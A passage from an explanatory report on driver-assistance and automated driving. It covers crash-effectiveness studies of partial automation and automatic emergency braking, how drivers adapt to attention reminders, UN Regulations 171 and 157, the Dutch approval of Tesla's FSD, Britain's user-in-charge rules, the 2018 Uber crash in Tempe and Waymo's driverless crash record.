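Something besides ProPILOT Assist must explain at least part of the difference in crashes between Rogues with and without it, whether in the cars or their owners. The highway figures alone suggest that the feature prevented about a quarter of the remaining crashes. But if it were responsible, the difference should shrink on slow local roads, where drivers seldom use it and where its lane centering works below 37 mph only behind another vehicle. The difference was at least as large on those roads.

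Better headlights are one possible explanation. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better of two headlight packages, and their advantage in lane-departure crashes on highways was greatest in the dark (rate ratio 0.57). Headlights should matter less in rear-end crashes, since the vehicle ahead has taillights. Buyers who paid for the optional system may also have driven more carefully.

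The slow-road check also has a weakness, because Cicchino knew how many miles the cars had driven but not on which roads. If owners with ProPILOT Assist did more of their driving on highways, dividing their slow-road crashes by all their miles would make them look safer on slow roads than they were, and would hide some of any real benefit on highways. But for this to explain the whole 43 percent difference in rear-end crashes, the share of their driving done on slow roads would have to be little more than half that of other owners. That seems a large difference between two groups who bought the same model.

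### Having the feature and using it

Both institutes knew which cars had partial automation but not whether it was on when a car crashed. Cicchino cites a field study in which drivers with Volvo's Pilot Assist used it for an average of 8 to 20 percent of their highway miles, depending on the version, with individual drivers ranging from 0.2 to 65 percent. Owners of 28 percent of the General Motors vehicles with Super Cruise, a hands-free system, never used it.

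Any effect these systems have on a car's overall crash rate is smaller when drivers seldom use them. If a system cut highway crashes by 30 percent while it was on, and drivers had it on for 20 percent of their highway miles, the car's highway crash rate would fall by about 6 percent. If the system instead increased crashes by 30 percent while on, the rate would rise by about 6 percent. The BMW interval, from 32 percent fewer crashes to 17 percent more, includes both results. These studies are therefore only weak evidence that supervised automation neither causes nor prevents crashes.

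Cicchino calculates that only 6 percent of US police-reported crashes in 2021 were of types relevant to partial automation and happened on interstate highways. If drivers used partial automation for half of their interstate miles, it could prevent at most about 3 percent of all crashes, and automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention already prevent some of those.

### When the machine backs up the driver

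Automatic emergency braking (AEB) reverses the roles of supervised automation, since the person drives and the system brakes only when a collision is close. The largest dataset on AEB comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which NHTSA and carmakers pool their records. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) linked equipment data for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police reports from 16 states.

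PARTS had no mileage figures in this study, so it used crashes in which another vehicle hit the study car from behind as a measure of how much people drove. The calculation for AEB, before statistical adjustments, is

effectiveness = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with AEB) / (striking ÷ struck, without AEB)

If cars without AEB hit the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind, and cars with AEB did so 50 times, AEB would be 50 percent effective. The method assumes that AEB does not change how often other vehicles hit the car from behind. Sudden braking might make those crashes more frequent, which would exaggerate the benefit, but PARTS cites a comparison with mileage data that supports the assumption. Cicchino's mileage-based estimate that Rogues with collision warning and AEB had 49 percent fewer rear-end crashes on highways is also almost the same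 as the PARTS estimate.

| Feature and the crashes it addresses | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB, rear-end | 49.1% fewer | 55.3% fewer | 41.8% fewer |
| Pedestrian AEB, frontal crashes with people outside vehicles | 8.5% fewer (injury crashes only) | 7.9% fewer | 10.0% fewer |
| Lane departure warning alone, single car leaving the road | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
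| Warning and lane keeping, single car leaving the road | 5.3% fewer | 9.2% fewer | Not significant |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centering, single car leaving the road | 4.4% fewer | 10.6% fewer | 12% fewer |

HLDI's latest study, on Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023, had similar results. According to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), cars with AEB and collision warning alone had 13 percent fewer property-damage claims, and cars with the largest bundle of features had 39 percent fewer. Injury claims were 9 and 21 percent lower, though the 21 percent was not statistically significant. The largest bundle included adaptive cruise control, newer versions of the older features, and AEB for reversing, which prevents many of the parking-lot bumps that make up most claims. The 39 percent therefore does not measure emergency intervention on the open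 road. Adding an alert for tired or distracted drivers brought no further benefit, perhaps because it starts only after about 20 minutes at 41 to 86 mph.

The PARTS and Cicchino figures do not directly test whether a machine backing up a person works better than a person backing up a machine. PARTS compared cars that had AEB with cars that did not. Cicchino compared partial automation with cars that already had the matching crash-avoidance feature, so partial automation had fewer crashes left to prevent. The cars with partial automation also had AEB, so they combined both arrangements. There is still good reason to expect the machine to be the better backup, since an emergency brake does not lose vigilance during a long drive, and a driver who is steering has to keep watching the road.

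The tasks also differ, since AEB has to recognize one kind of emergency and brake, while a supervising driver must catch any fault in steering or speed. Machines do much less well at harder backup tasks. Lane keeping, for example, prevents only about one road departure in 20. Exposure differs too, because most drivers leave AEB on for every trip but must choose to start partial automation. Lane departure prevention falls in between, since only about half of drivers keep it on, and in the Rogue they had to switch it on for each trip.

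A direct test would compare similar highway trips with the automation on and off, keeping AEB active in both. Until someone runs that test, the evidence better supports Cicchino's recommendation to keep AEB active whenever a driver is supervising than it supports a general ranking of the two arrangements.

### Newer cars

The Nissan and BMW systems were early designs, and Cicchino says they do not represent what those companies sell now. Newer sensors and software might perform better, although a more reliable system could make its driver less attentive.

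Data on newer cars only partly answer this objection. PARTS found that AEB's reduction in rear-end crashes rose from 45.5 percent in 2015–17 models to 51.6 percent in 2021–23 models. The effect of the lane features did not change significantly between 2015–19 and 2020–23 models. In the newer group, cars with lane centering had significantly fewer road departures with moderate or worse injuries than cars with no lane features. But cars with lane keeping and no centering had similar reductions overall, so it is doubtful that the centering was responsible. PARTS also did not know whether each car's lane centering worked together with adaptive cruise control, as partial automation requires.

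A University of Michigan and GM study of GM vehicles from 2020 to 2024 used more than 700,000 police-reported crashes. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports reductions in injury crashes ranging from 14 percent for lane keeping to 57 percent for automatic emergency braking. Again, these features step in while a person drives.

*Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), the newest PARTS study, looks for conditions in which cars with a given feature appear in crashes more often than expected. The conditions for AEB included older drivers, curves and wintry roads. Those for the bundle with lane centering were drivers aged 65 and over, and roads with three lanes or with five or more. The study gives no new estimate of effectiveness and could not determine whether the systems were on.

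Some evidence favors newer partial automation. In a study of Cadillac drivers cited by Cicchino, LeBlanc and colleagues found that hard braking was less likely with Super Cruise on than during manual driving in similar conditions. Less hard braking does not necessarily mean fewer crashes, however. When Leslie and colleagues compared GM vehicles with and without Super Cruise on highways, they found no meaningful difference in rear-end or lane-departure crashes.

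### How drivers adapt to attention reminders

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab have also studied how drivers behave while supervising automation. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two month-long studies. In one, 29 volunteers drove a 2017 Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on than when driving unassisted on highways. The volunteers were in three groups, each with a different software version. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third, which had updated attention reminders, was distracted throughout the month for more than 30 percent of the time the system was on. The drivers chose when to switch it on, so they may have picked easy stretches of road where they would have done these things more often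 anyway.

In the other study, 14 people new to partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. In about half of these cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen of those locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip, and one driver caused 12 of these lockouts.

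Between the first and fourth weeks, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 percent and escalated warnings fell by 64 percent. Around the time of each reminder, drivers were looking away, doing other things and taking both hands off the wheel more often than before. Escalations fell even though drivers were less attentive, because they had learned to answer the reminder quickly and go back to what they were doing. The percentages are rough because they come from 14 drivers and one car model, but they suggest how drivers in NHTSA's Autopilot cases could pass the car's check without watching the road.

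### Whether shared steering keeps drivers engaged

Another approach, shared steering, keeps the driver physically involved by leaving lane centering on while the driver makes small corrections within the lane. At the time of the study, Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist worked this way, while Tesla's Autopilot and GM's Super Cruise switched off lane centering when the driver steered.

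Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 regular users of these systems, about 315 for each manufacturer. Participants watched videos of an empty highway, a pickup and trailer hugging the lane line, and the same pickup and trailer weaving, then said what they would do with their own system on. Owners of shared-steering systems were more likely than other owners to say they would steer to one side of the lane, by 36 percent on the empty highway, 26 percent beside the steady trailer and 29 percent beside the weaving one. They were also 40 percent less likely to say they would keep both hands off the wheel beside the steady trailer (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 61 percent) and 48 percent less likely beside the weaving one (22 to 67 percent). Hand use did not clearly differ on the empty highway.

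The gap in hand use was small in absolute terms. In the weaving-trailer scenario, 9 percent of Tesla owners and 11 percent of GM owners said they would use no hands, compared with 7 percent of Ford owners and 3 percent of Nissan owners. Most owners in every group believed that their system shared the steering, whether or not it did, so if the design influenced them, they were probably not aware of it. The owners had also chosen their cars, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and the study recorded intentions rather than driving. The results suggest that shared steering is promising, but they do not show that it keeps drivers attentive or prevents crashes.

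### What the safeguard ratings require

IIHS has used such findings to develop a rating for partial automation. Its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) covers 14 systems.

| Area | Main requirements | Systems that met them |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Detects whether the driver is looking at the road and has hands on the wheel or ready to take it | 0 |
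| Attention reminders | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, then a third kind or a slowdown before 20 seconds | 4 |
| Emergency procedure | Starts slowing within 35 seconds, calls for help, and locks the driver out for the rest of the drive | 1 |
| Lane changes | Driver starts or confirms each one | 12 |
| Restart after a stop | No automatic restart after more than two minutes or while the driver looks away | 7 |
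| Shared steering | Lane centering stays on when the driver steers within the lane | 11 |
| Safety features | Works only with seat belt fastened and AEB and lane departure prevention on | 3 |

IIHS gave no system its top rating of good. It rated one acceptable (Lexus Teammate), two marginal and 11 poor. The 11 included both Tesla systems, which IIHS tested with software from before the December 2023 recall.

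The ratings measure whether a car has these safeguards and do not measure crashes. A system could meet the standard for reminders and still let a driver look away for ten seconds. In most of the frontal Autopilot crashes that NHTSA timed, the hazard was in view for less time than that, so a driver who looked away just as it appeared could have crashed before the first alert was due. The standard would therefore help mainly against longer lapses of attention.

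## United Nations car rules on attention and takeover

Carmakers can ignore the IIHS safeguard ratings and accept a poor grade, but in Europe they must include comparable safeguards before they can sell a car. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), writes technical rules that the European Union, Japan and other members apply. An approval authority assesses each new type of car against these rules before it goes on sale, whereas US manufacturers certify their own cars and NHTSA checks them once they are on the road. UN Regulation 171 covers partial automation, and UN Regulation 157 covers a form of conditional automation for motorways.

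### How Regulation 171 detects an inattentive driver

Under Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, the driver remains responsible for the car at all times. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) defines "driver disengagement" broadly, as the system's determination that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. The car has to apply a narrower test, under which drivers count as disengaged when they take their hands off the steering wheel, or when their gaze or head points away from every area relevant to driving. The dashboard does not count as a relevant area. A driver who looks back counts as re-engaged after a "sufficient duration", which must be at least 200 milliseconds.

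The original text of the regulation sets deadlines for warnings at speeds above 10 km/h. The table shows the cumulative deadlines for a driver who never responds. Manufacturers may warn earlier or skip stages.

| Seconds since the lapse began | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Visual request to hold the wheel | Visual request to look at the road, usually with sound or vibration |
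| 8 | | Stronger request, always with sound or vibration |
| 13 | | Alert telling the driver to take control immediately |
| 15 | Request with added sound or vibration | |
| 18 | | Car begins an automatic stop |
| 25 | Car begins an automatic stop | |

Every time in the hands column can be five seconds later if the car confirms that the driver is watching the road. On the eyes timetable, a car at 130 km/h travels 650 meters between when the driver looks away and when the car begins to stop. A system that proposes or starts lane changes must also be able to move toward a slower or emergency lane during a stop on a highway. After more than one automatic stop, the system must be unavailable for the rest of the drive.

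Earlier rules, in UN Regulation 79, were much weaker. Mütze (2024) describes them in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, written for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group. The car had to check only whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. If they were not, it gave a first warning after 15 seconds and an audible one after 30, and the system switched off after a minute. A car traveling at 120 km/h covers two kilometers in that time.

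Regulation 171 also sets requirements for the automation that the driver supervises. The car must have automatic emergency braking, and the assistance system may not suppress it, which matches Cicchino's recommendation. A driver with a realistic reaction time must be able to keep control of the car whatever the system does, including when it fails. But the system only has to "aim to" detect when it has reached its limits, such as poor visibility. UNECE uses that phrase for duties a car may not always be able to fulfill. If the system cannot detect a particular limit, the manufacturer must document this and convince the authority that the car is still safe. NHTSA is examining this weakness in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), where drivers got no alert until just before impact.

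### What five seconds allow

Mütze welcomed the new gaze check but objected to the five-second limit. A 2006 study of everyday driving by Klauer and colleagues found that looking away from the road for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. European rules for ordinary distraction warnings already required an alert after 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h, and allowed 1.5 seconds more in exceptional situations. The draft of Regulation 171 combined these into a five-second limit for all situations, although assisted drivers are more prone to distraction than other drivers. Mütze asked for two seconds or, failing that, 3.5, but the adopted text kept five.

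Like the ten-second standard in the IIHS ratings, the five-second limit helps mainly against longer lapses of attention. NHTSA timed how long the hazard was visible in 109 frontal Autopilot crashes. In 50 of them, it was visible for less than five seconds, so a driver who looked away just as the hazard appeared would have crashed before the warning came. In another 40, it was visible for five to ten seconds, so the same driver would have had at most five seconds left after the warning, which is not always enough to stop.

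The minimum re-engagement time is also short. Someone who repeatedly looked at a phone for 4.8 seconds and then at the road for 0.2 seconds would watch the road 4 percent of the time without reaching the five-second limit. Manufacturers must have a strategy for such repeated glances, such as an immediate warning or a longer re-engagement time, but they decide the details. The lockout has a similar gap. In the month-long IIHS study, Tesla drivers learned to answer reminders within seconds and go back to what they were doing. Drivers who do this would never trigger the minimum lockout because they never cause an automatic stop.

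Even a perfect gaze camera measures only where the eyes point. UNECE acknowledges in the regulation's introduction that monitoring systems cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement", in which a driver looks at the road while thinking about something else. Mackworth's observers missed their clock's double steps even though they were facing it.

### Amendments for hands-free driving

The 2024 text left its paragraphs on hands-free driving empty and marked them as reserved. The first set of amendments, known as the 01 series, began to fill them and became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, the two main changes are that cars may start maneuvers such as lane changes themselves and may skip the requests to hold the wheel.

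In June 2026 the forum adopted a 02 series, which extends system-initiated maneuvers to roads other than highways, permits them during hands-free driving, strengthens driver monitoring, and requires manufacturers to report safety-critical events (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). A further proposal would let cars that meet the 01 series omit hands-on requests at speeds up to 130 km/h on "highway-like roads". According to GlobalAutoRegs, these roads must have at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between the directions of traffic, and no intersections or level crossings. In May 2026 the forum's working party on automated vehicles sent the proposal to a vote scheduled for November.

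At a working-party session in January 2026, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that earlier versions of the regulation had been safe enough, and whether anyone had evaluated them before amending them again. Norway asked similar questions, according to the session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). The chair of the task force that drafted the amendments answered that each phase had added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The report records no evaluation in reply, only that the working party would welcome safety data from all delegations. Norway also warned that combining hands-free driving with system-initiated maneuvers might bring supervised assistance too close to automated driving. In May, its expert asked what safety benefit the highway-like category would bring, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report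 to GRVA* (2026).

China said at the January session that it was following Regulation 171 closely while developing a national standard of its own.

Mütze, in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, argues for prohibiting both functions in supervised cars until scientists agree that they are safe. The case for allowing them rests mainly on the gaze check. In the Autopilot crashes at emergency scenes, drivers with their hands on the wheel still failed to react, so a camera that tracks the eyes probably measures supervision better than a torque sensor. But the regulation originally included both hand and gaze checks, and a driver whose hands are in their lap needs extra time to steer around a hazard even after seeing it.

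### The Dutch approval of Tesla's FSD

On April 10, 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's FSD (Supervised), the first test of these rules on a system that handles city streets as well as highways. The European approval is provisionally valid in the Netherlands. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla submitted documents on more than 400 requirements under Regulation 171 and Article 39 exemptions in the EU's vehicle-approval law. Article 39 lets a member state approve technology for which no harmonized rules exist yet (heise online, *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*). Ford's hands-free BlueCruise had reached European roads by the same route.

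Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but RDW says sensors check whether their eyes are on the road and their hands are available to take over. A driver who is repeatedly inattentive temporarily cannot use the system. RDW warns against comparing it with the American version of FSD, which runs different software.

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, at first claimed that strict driver monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". After a debate in the Dutch parliament in June, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* called it "at least as safe as" the others. RDW had carried out more than 1,000 test runs over 18 months and examined data from 1.8 million kilometers driven with FSD in Europe. It compared test vehicles running FSD with recent Teslas that did not have it. RDW does not publish everything because manufacturers submit commercially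 sensitive information. Its explanation gives no crash rates and does not identify who drove the test vehicles. If they were trained test drivers, the comparison would reveal little about how well ordinary owners supervise the system.

In an early result from Dutch roads, RDW reports that by mid-June nearly 40,000 cars with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometers "without any relevant incidents". RDW does not define a relevant incident or say whether FSD was on for all those kilometers. Even zero incidents over that distance would be compatible with a true rate of up to about one per 8 million kilometers (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval, 3 divided by 24 million). Fatal crashes are much rarer. At a hypothetical rate of one per 200 million kilometers, we would expect only 0.12 fatal crashes over this distance, so their absence is no evidence of an improvement. RDW has since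 raised Tesla's reporting duty from yearly to monthly, which should produce better data.

The approval can extend to the whole EU only if a majority of member states on the responsible committee support it. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), said in June that it was assessing the system for Finnish conditions. ETSC argues in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that FSD appears to go beyond even the 02 series of Regulation 171, and finds RDW's claim of a safety benefit hard to reconcile with the evidence. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, ETSC also objects that the procedure could turn one country's decision into European policy without public deliberation.

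### Regulation 157 and the takeover request

Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, a form of conditional automation that drives the car on motorway-type roads while the person in the driver's seat does something else. The first version limited these systems to 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), the limit rose to 130 km/h in January 2023. The forum has since adopted separate rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports.

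Under Regulation 157, a driver does not have to watch the road but must stay available. The car treats the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of the car's controls. If the signs are missing, the car warns the driver. If the driver does not respond within 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand.

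The car also requests a takeover when it detects a fault or approaches the end of the conditions it can handle. It must keep driving while it waits. Screens the driver was using for other activities must switch off at once, according to the regulation's introduction, as reproduced by MarkLines, an automotive information service. Within four seconds the request must become more insistent. If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk maneuver", slowing down and stopping with its hazard lights on.

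The car must wait at least ten seconds after the takeover request before it begins to stop, except after a severe failure, when it can begin immediately. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 361 meters in those ten seconds. Braking at 4 meters per second squared, the normal maximum for this maneuver, takes about 163 meters more, so a car that held its speed while waiting would need over half a kilometer to stop after the request. For a planned event such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before the exit. If an unexpected hazard leaves much less room, the automation has to brake or swerve by itself.

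### How long drivers take to resume control

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. That is well under the ten seconds allowed, but averages for particular groups and situations ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device or doing a task that occupied their eyes. They were quicker when the situation was urgent and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, though few owners will get such practice if the system works well.

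Whether a takeover deadline works depends more on slow drivers than on the average driver. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. They took between 2 and 26 seconds when they had been watching the road (median about 4.6) and between 3 and 21 seconds when they had been reading (median about 6.1). An alarm would probably have made some of the slower drivers respond sooner. Still, if only one driver in a hundred needed more than ten seconds, a million takeover requests would lead to as many as 10,000 automatic stops, some in moving traffic.

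These takeover times mostly end at the driver's first action, such as touching the wheel or pressing a pedal. Understanding the traffic takes longer. A driver who looks up from a film has to find out which lane the car is in, how fast the vehicles behind are approaching, and why the car asked for help. In the simulator study *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), drivers could need 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off before their steering settled. The plant operators Bainbridge described dealt with the same problem by coming in early to get a feel for the process.

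Regulation 157 partly distinguishes holding the wheel from paying attention. During a takeover request, holding the wheel switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, based on whether the eyes or head point toward the road or mirrors. Steering firmly enough to override the system also switches it off. Neither the attention check nor the steering force can establish that the driver has seen a particular hazard, such as a motorcycle in the next lane.

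### Britain's user-in-charge

Before the United Kingdom passed its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission to review the law. In their joint 2022 report, the commissions advised against counting a car as self-driving if its safety depends on a person watching passively. They argued that people find it harder to monitor a task than to do it, and that it would be unfair to blame them for failing at something people are known to do badly.

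Under the Act, a car drives autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately if needed. The car must also be able to travel safely and legally in that mode. Partial automation therefore does not qualify, however good the driver-monitoring camera is.

Some authorized cars will still need a person on board who can take over when asked. The Act calls this person the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, the company behind the authorized system is responsible for how it drives, and the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution if, for example, it speeds or runs a red light. Users-in-charge must still be fit to drive and keep other duties, such as insuring the car. They become responsible for the driving again when they take control, or when the time allowed by a takeover request runs out.

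The legal consequences differ sharply from those under Regulation 171, where a driver remains responsible for the system's error even after hours of faultless driving. But the user-in-charge must still regain an understanding of the traffic within a fixed time, and the Act does not make that easier. In 2025 the government planned to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027. Until then, Britain relies on an official list of self-driving vehicles under a 2018 law. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes this arrangement.

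### Signs of attention and tests of performance

Most of these duties involve checking for a sign that the driver is able to supervise. A few require the driver to act, and the automatic stop works without driver input.

| Duty | What the car checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel (171) | Contact with the wheel | The driver is looking elsewhere |
| Eyes on the road (171) | Direction of gaze or head | The driver looks at a hazard without noticing it |
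| Confirming a proposed lane change (171) | The driver's consent | The driver agrees without checking the mirror |
| Answering an order to take control (171) | Steering without assistance | The driver steers badly |
| Staying available (157) | Two signs of wakefulness in 30 seconds | The driver is awake but absorbed in a film |
| Taking over (157) | Steering, or a grip on the wheel with eyes or head toward the road | The driver misjudges the traffic |
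| Automatic stop (both) | Nothing further from the driver | The car stops in a dangerous place |

None of these checks measures what share of the system's mistakes drivers correct in time. A regulator could estimate this by having ordinary owners drive a test track on which the system makes planned mistakes. The track and road tests for approval under Regulation 171 instead check whether the system works as described and remains controllable.

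Crash data could show whether the signs are good enough, and Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in use. It defines a safety-critical occurrence as a collision, while the system is on, that injures someone badly enough to need medical assistance or sets off an airbag or similar device. This includes some crashes that airbag counts alone would miss. It also includes collisions in which the system had dropped into standby, but not those in which the driver switched it off a second before impact. NHTSA's 30-second window for Autopilot would include both. Even with complete counts, showing that the warnings prevent crashes would require mileage data and a comparison group, which the Autopilot investigation lacked.

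## Robotaxis with and without a person on board

Car owners who supervise automation are usually trying to get somewhere and have no training for the task. Companies developing driverless cars should get better oversight, because they pay trained operators to sit behind the wheel and watch. Even so, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018 while its operator was looking down. Waymo has since run a large taxi service with nobody behind the wheel.

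### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The table is based on the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which drew on the car's logs and cameras.

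| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
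| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision; suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Plans a gradual slowdown and sounds an alert | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, which switches the automation off |

The car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

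The software had detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. But whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's movement history, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was walking toward the car's lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Once the software predicted a collision, avoiding it would have required braking harder than Uber's limit of 7 meters per second squared, although the SUV could brake at about 9. In such an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might have caused violent, unnecessary maneuvers. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began, but only when the car was less than four meters from Herzberg. When the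 delay ended, braking within the limit still could not prevent the crash, so the software did not brake hard even to reduce the impact.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

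### How Uber supervised its operator

Uber's design relied on Vasquez to respond in an emergency. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down toward the bottom of the console, once for 26.5 seconds straight. A television show was streaming on her video service account throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

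Even an attentive operator, like a driver supervising Tesla's FSD, would have had trouble telling whether the software was about to brake. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, although they regularly encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training, some of it with dummies that simulated jaywalkers, and had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber prohibited phone use and told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash.

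About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one. The second operator had recorded unusual events on a laptop, and the person watching the road now had to do this on a simpler tablet. Uber said the change allowed it to run more test cars, but it also left Vasquez without a colleague who might have spotted Herzberg or told Vasquez to put the phone away.

The NTSB named the failure of the operator, Vasquez, to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to address automation complacency as contributing factors. It called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of complacency. Streaming a show throughout a trip is more deliberate than the gradual loss of vigilance in Mackworth's clock experiments, but easier for a company to detect.

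When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second employee back in the car and installed a camera that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and limited tests to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Because Uber changed so much at once and drove so little, later crash counts could not have shown how much better oversight contributed. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the revised software alone braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

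### The moral crumple zone

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor said Vasquez "had one job and one job only," according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program while the show played on another phone. They argued that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee.

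*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discusses the Tempe crash as an example of a wider pattern. The person nearest the machine takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. One of its main examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator. The operators made wrong decisions based on misleading readings, and early headlines blamed human error.

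Vasquez only partly fits the description. If the NTSB is right that an attentive operator probably had time to act, she had more control than the plant operators did. But Uber decided to delay the braking, give no early alert, disable the Volvo system and leave one person to watch. Elish, writing before the NTSB had finished its investigation, questioned whether the safety driver's job was reasonable. Her argument is about how the public perceives blame, not legal liability.

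The case matters for oversight requirements because naming an overseer provides someone to hold accountable, whether or not that person can prevent errors. A company that expects the overseer to take the blame may also have less reason to fix its machine. Uber did face some consequences, since it settled with Herzberg's family and Arizona's governor suspended its testing. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act is meant to avoid misplaced blame by making the company responsible while an authorized car drives itself.

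### Waymo's crash record without a driver

According to Elish, Google's self-driving project decided it could not reasonably solve the "handoff problem", in which the car does most of the driving but returns control to a person when something unexpected or difficult happens. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to other cities.

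By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its safety website compares crash rates over that distance with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
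| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals are calculated from the crash counts these figures imply (about 183, 80 and 3) and treat the human benchmark as exact. They therefore account for random variation in Waymo's crash counts but not for a badly chosen benchmark.

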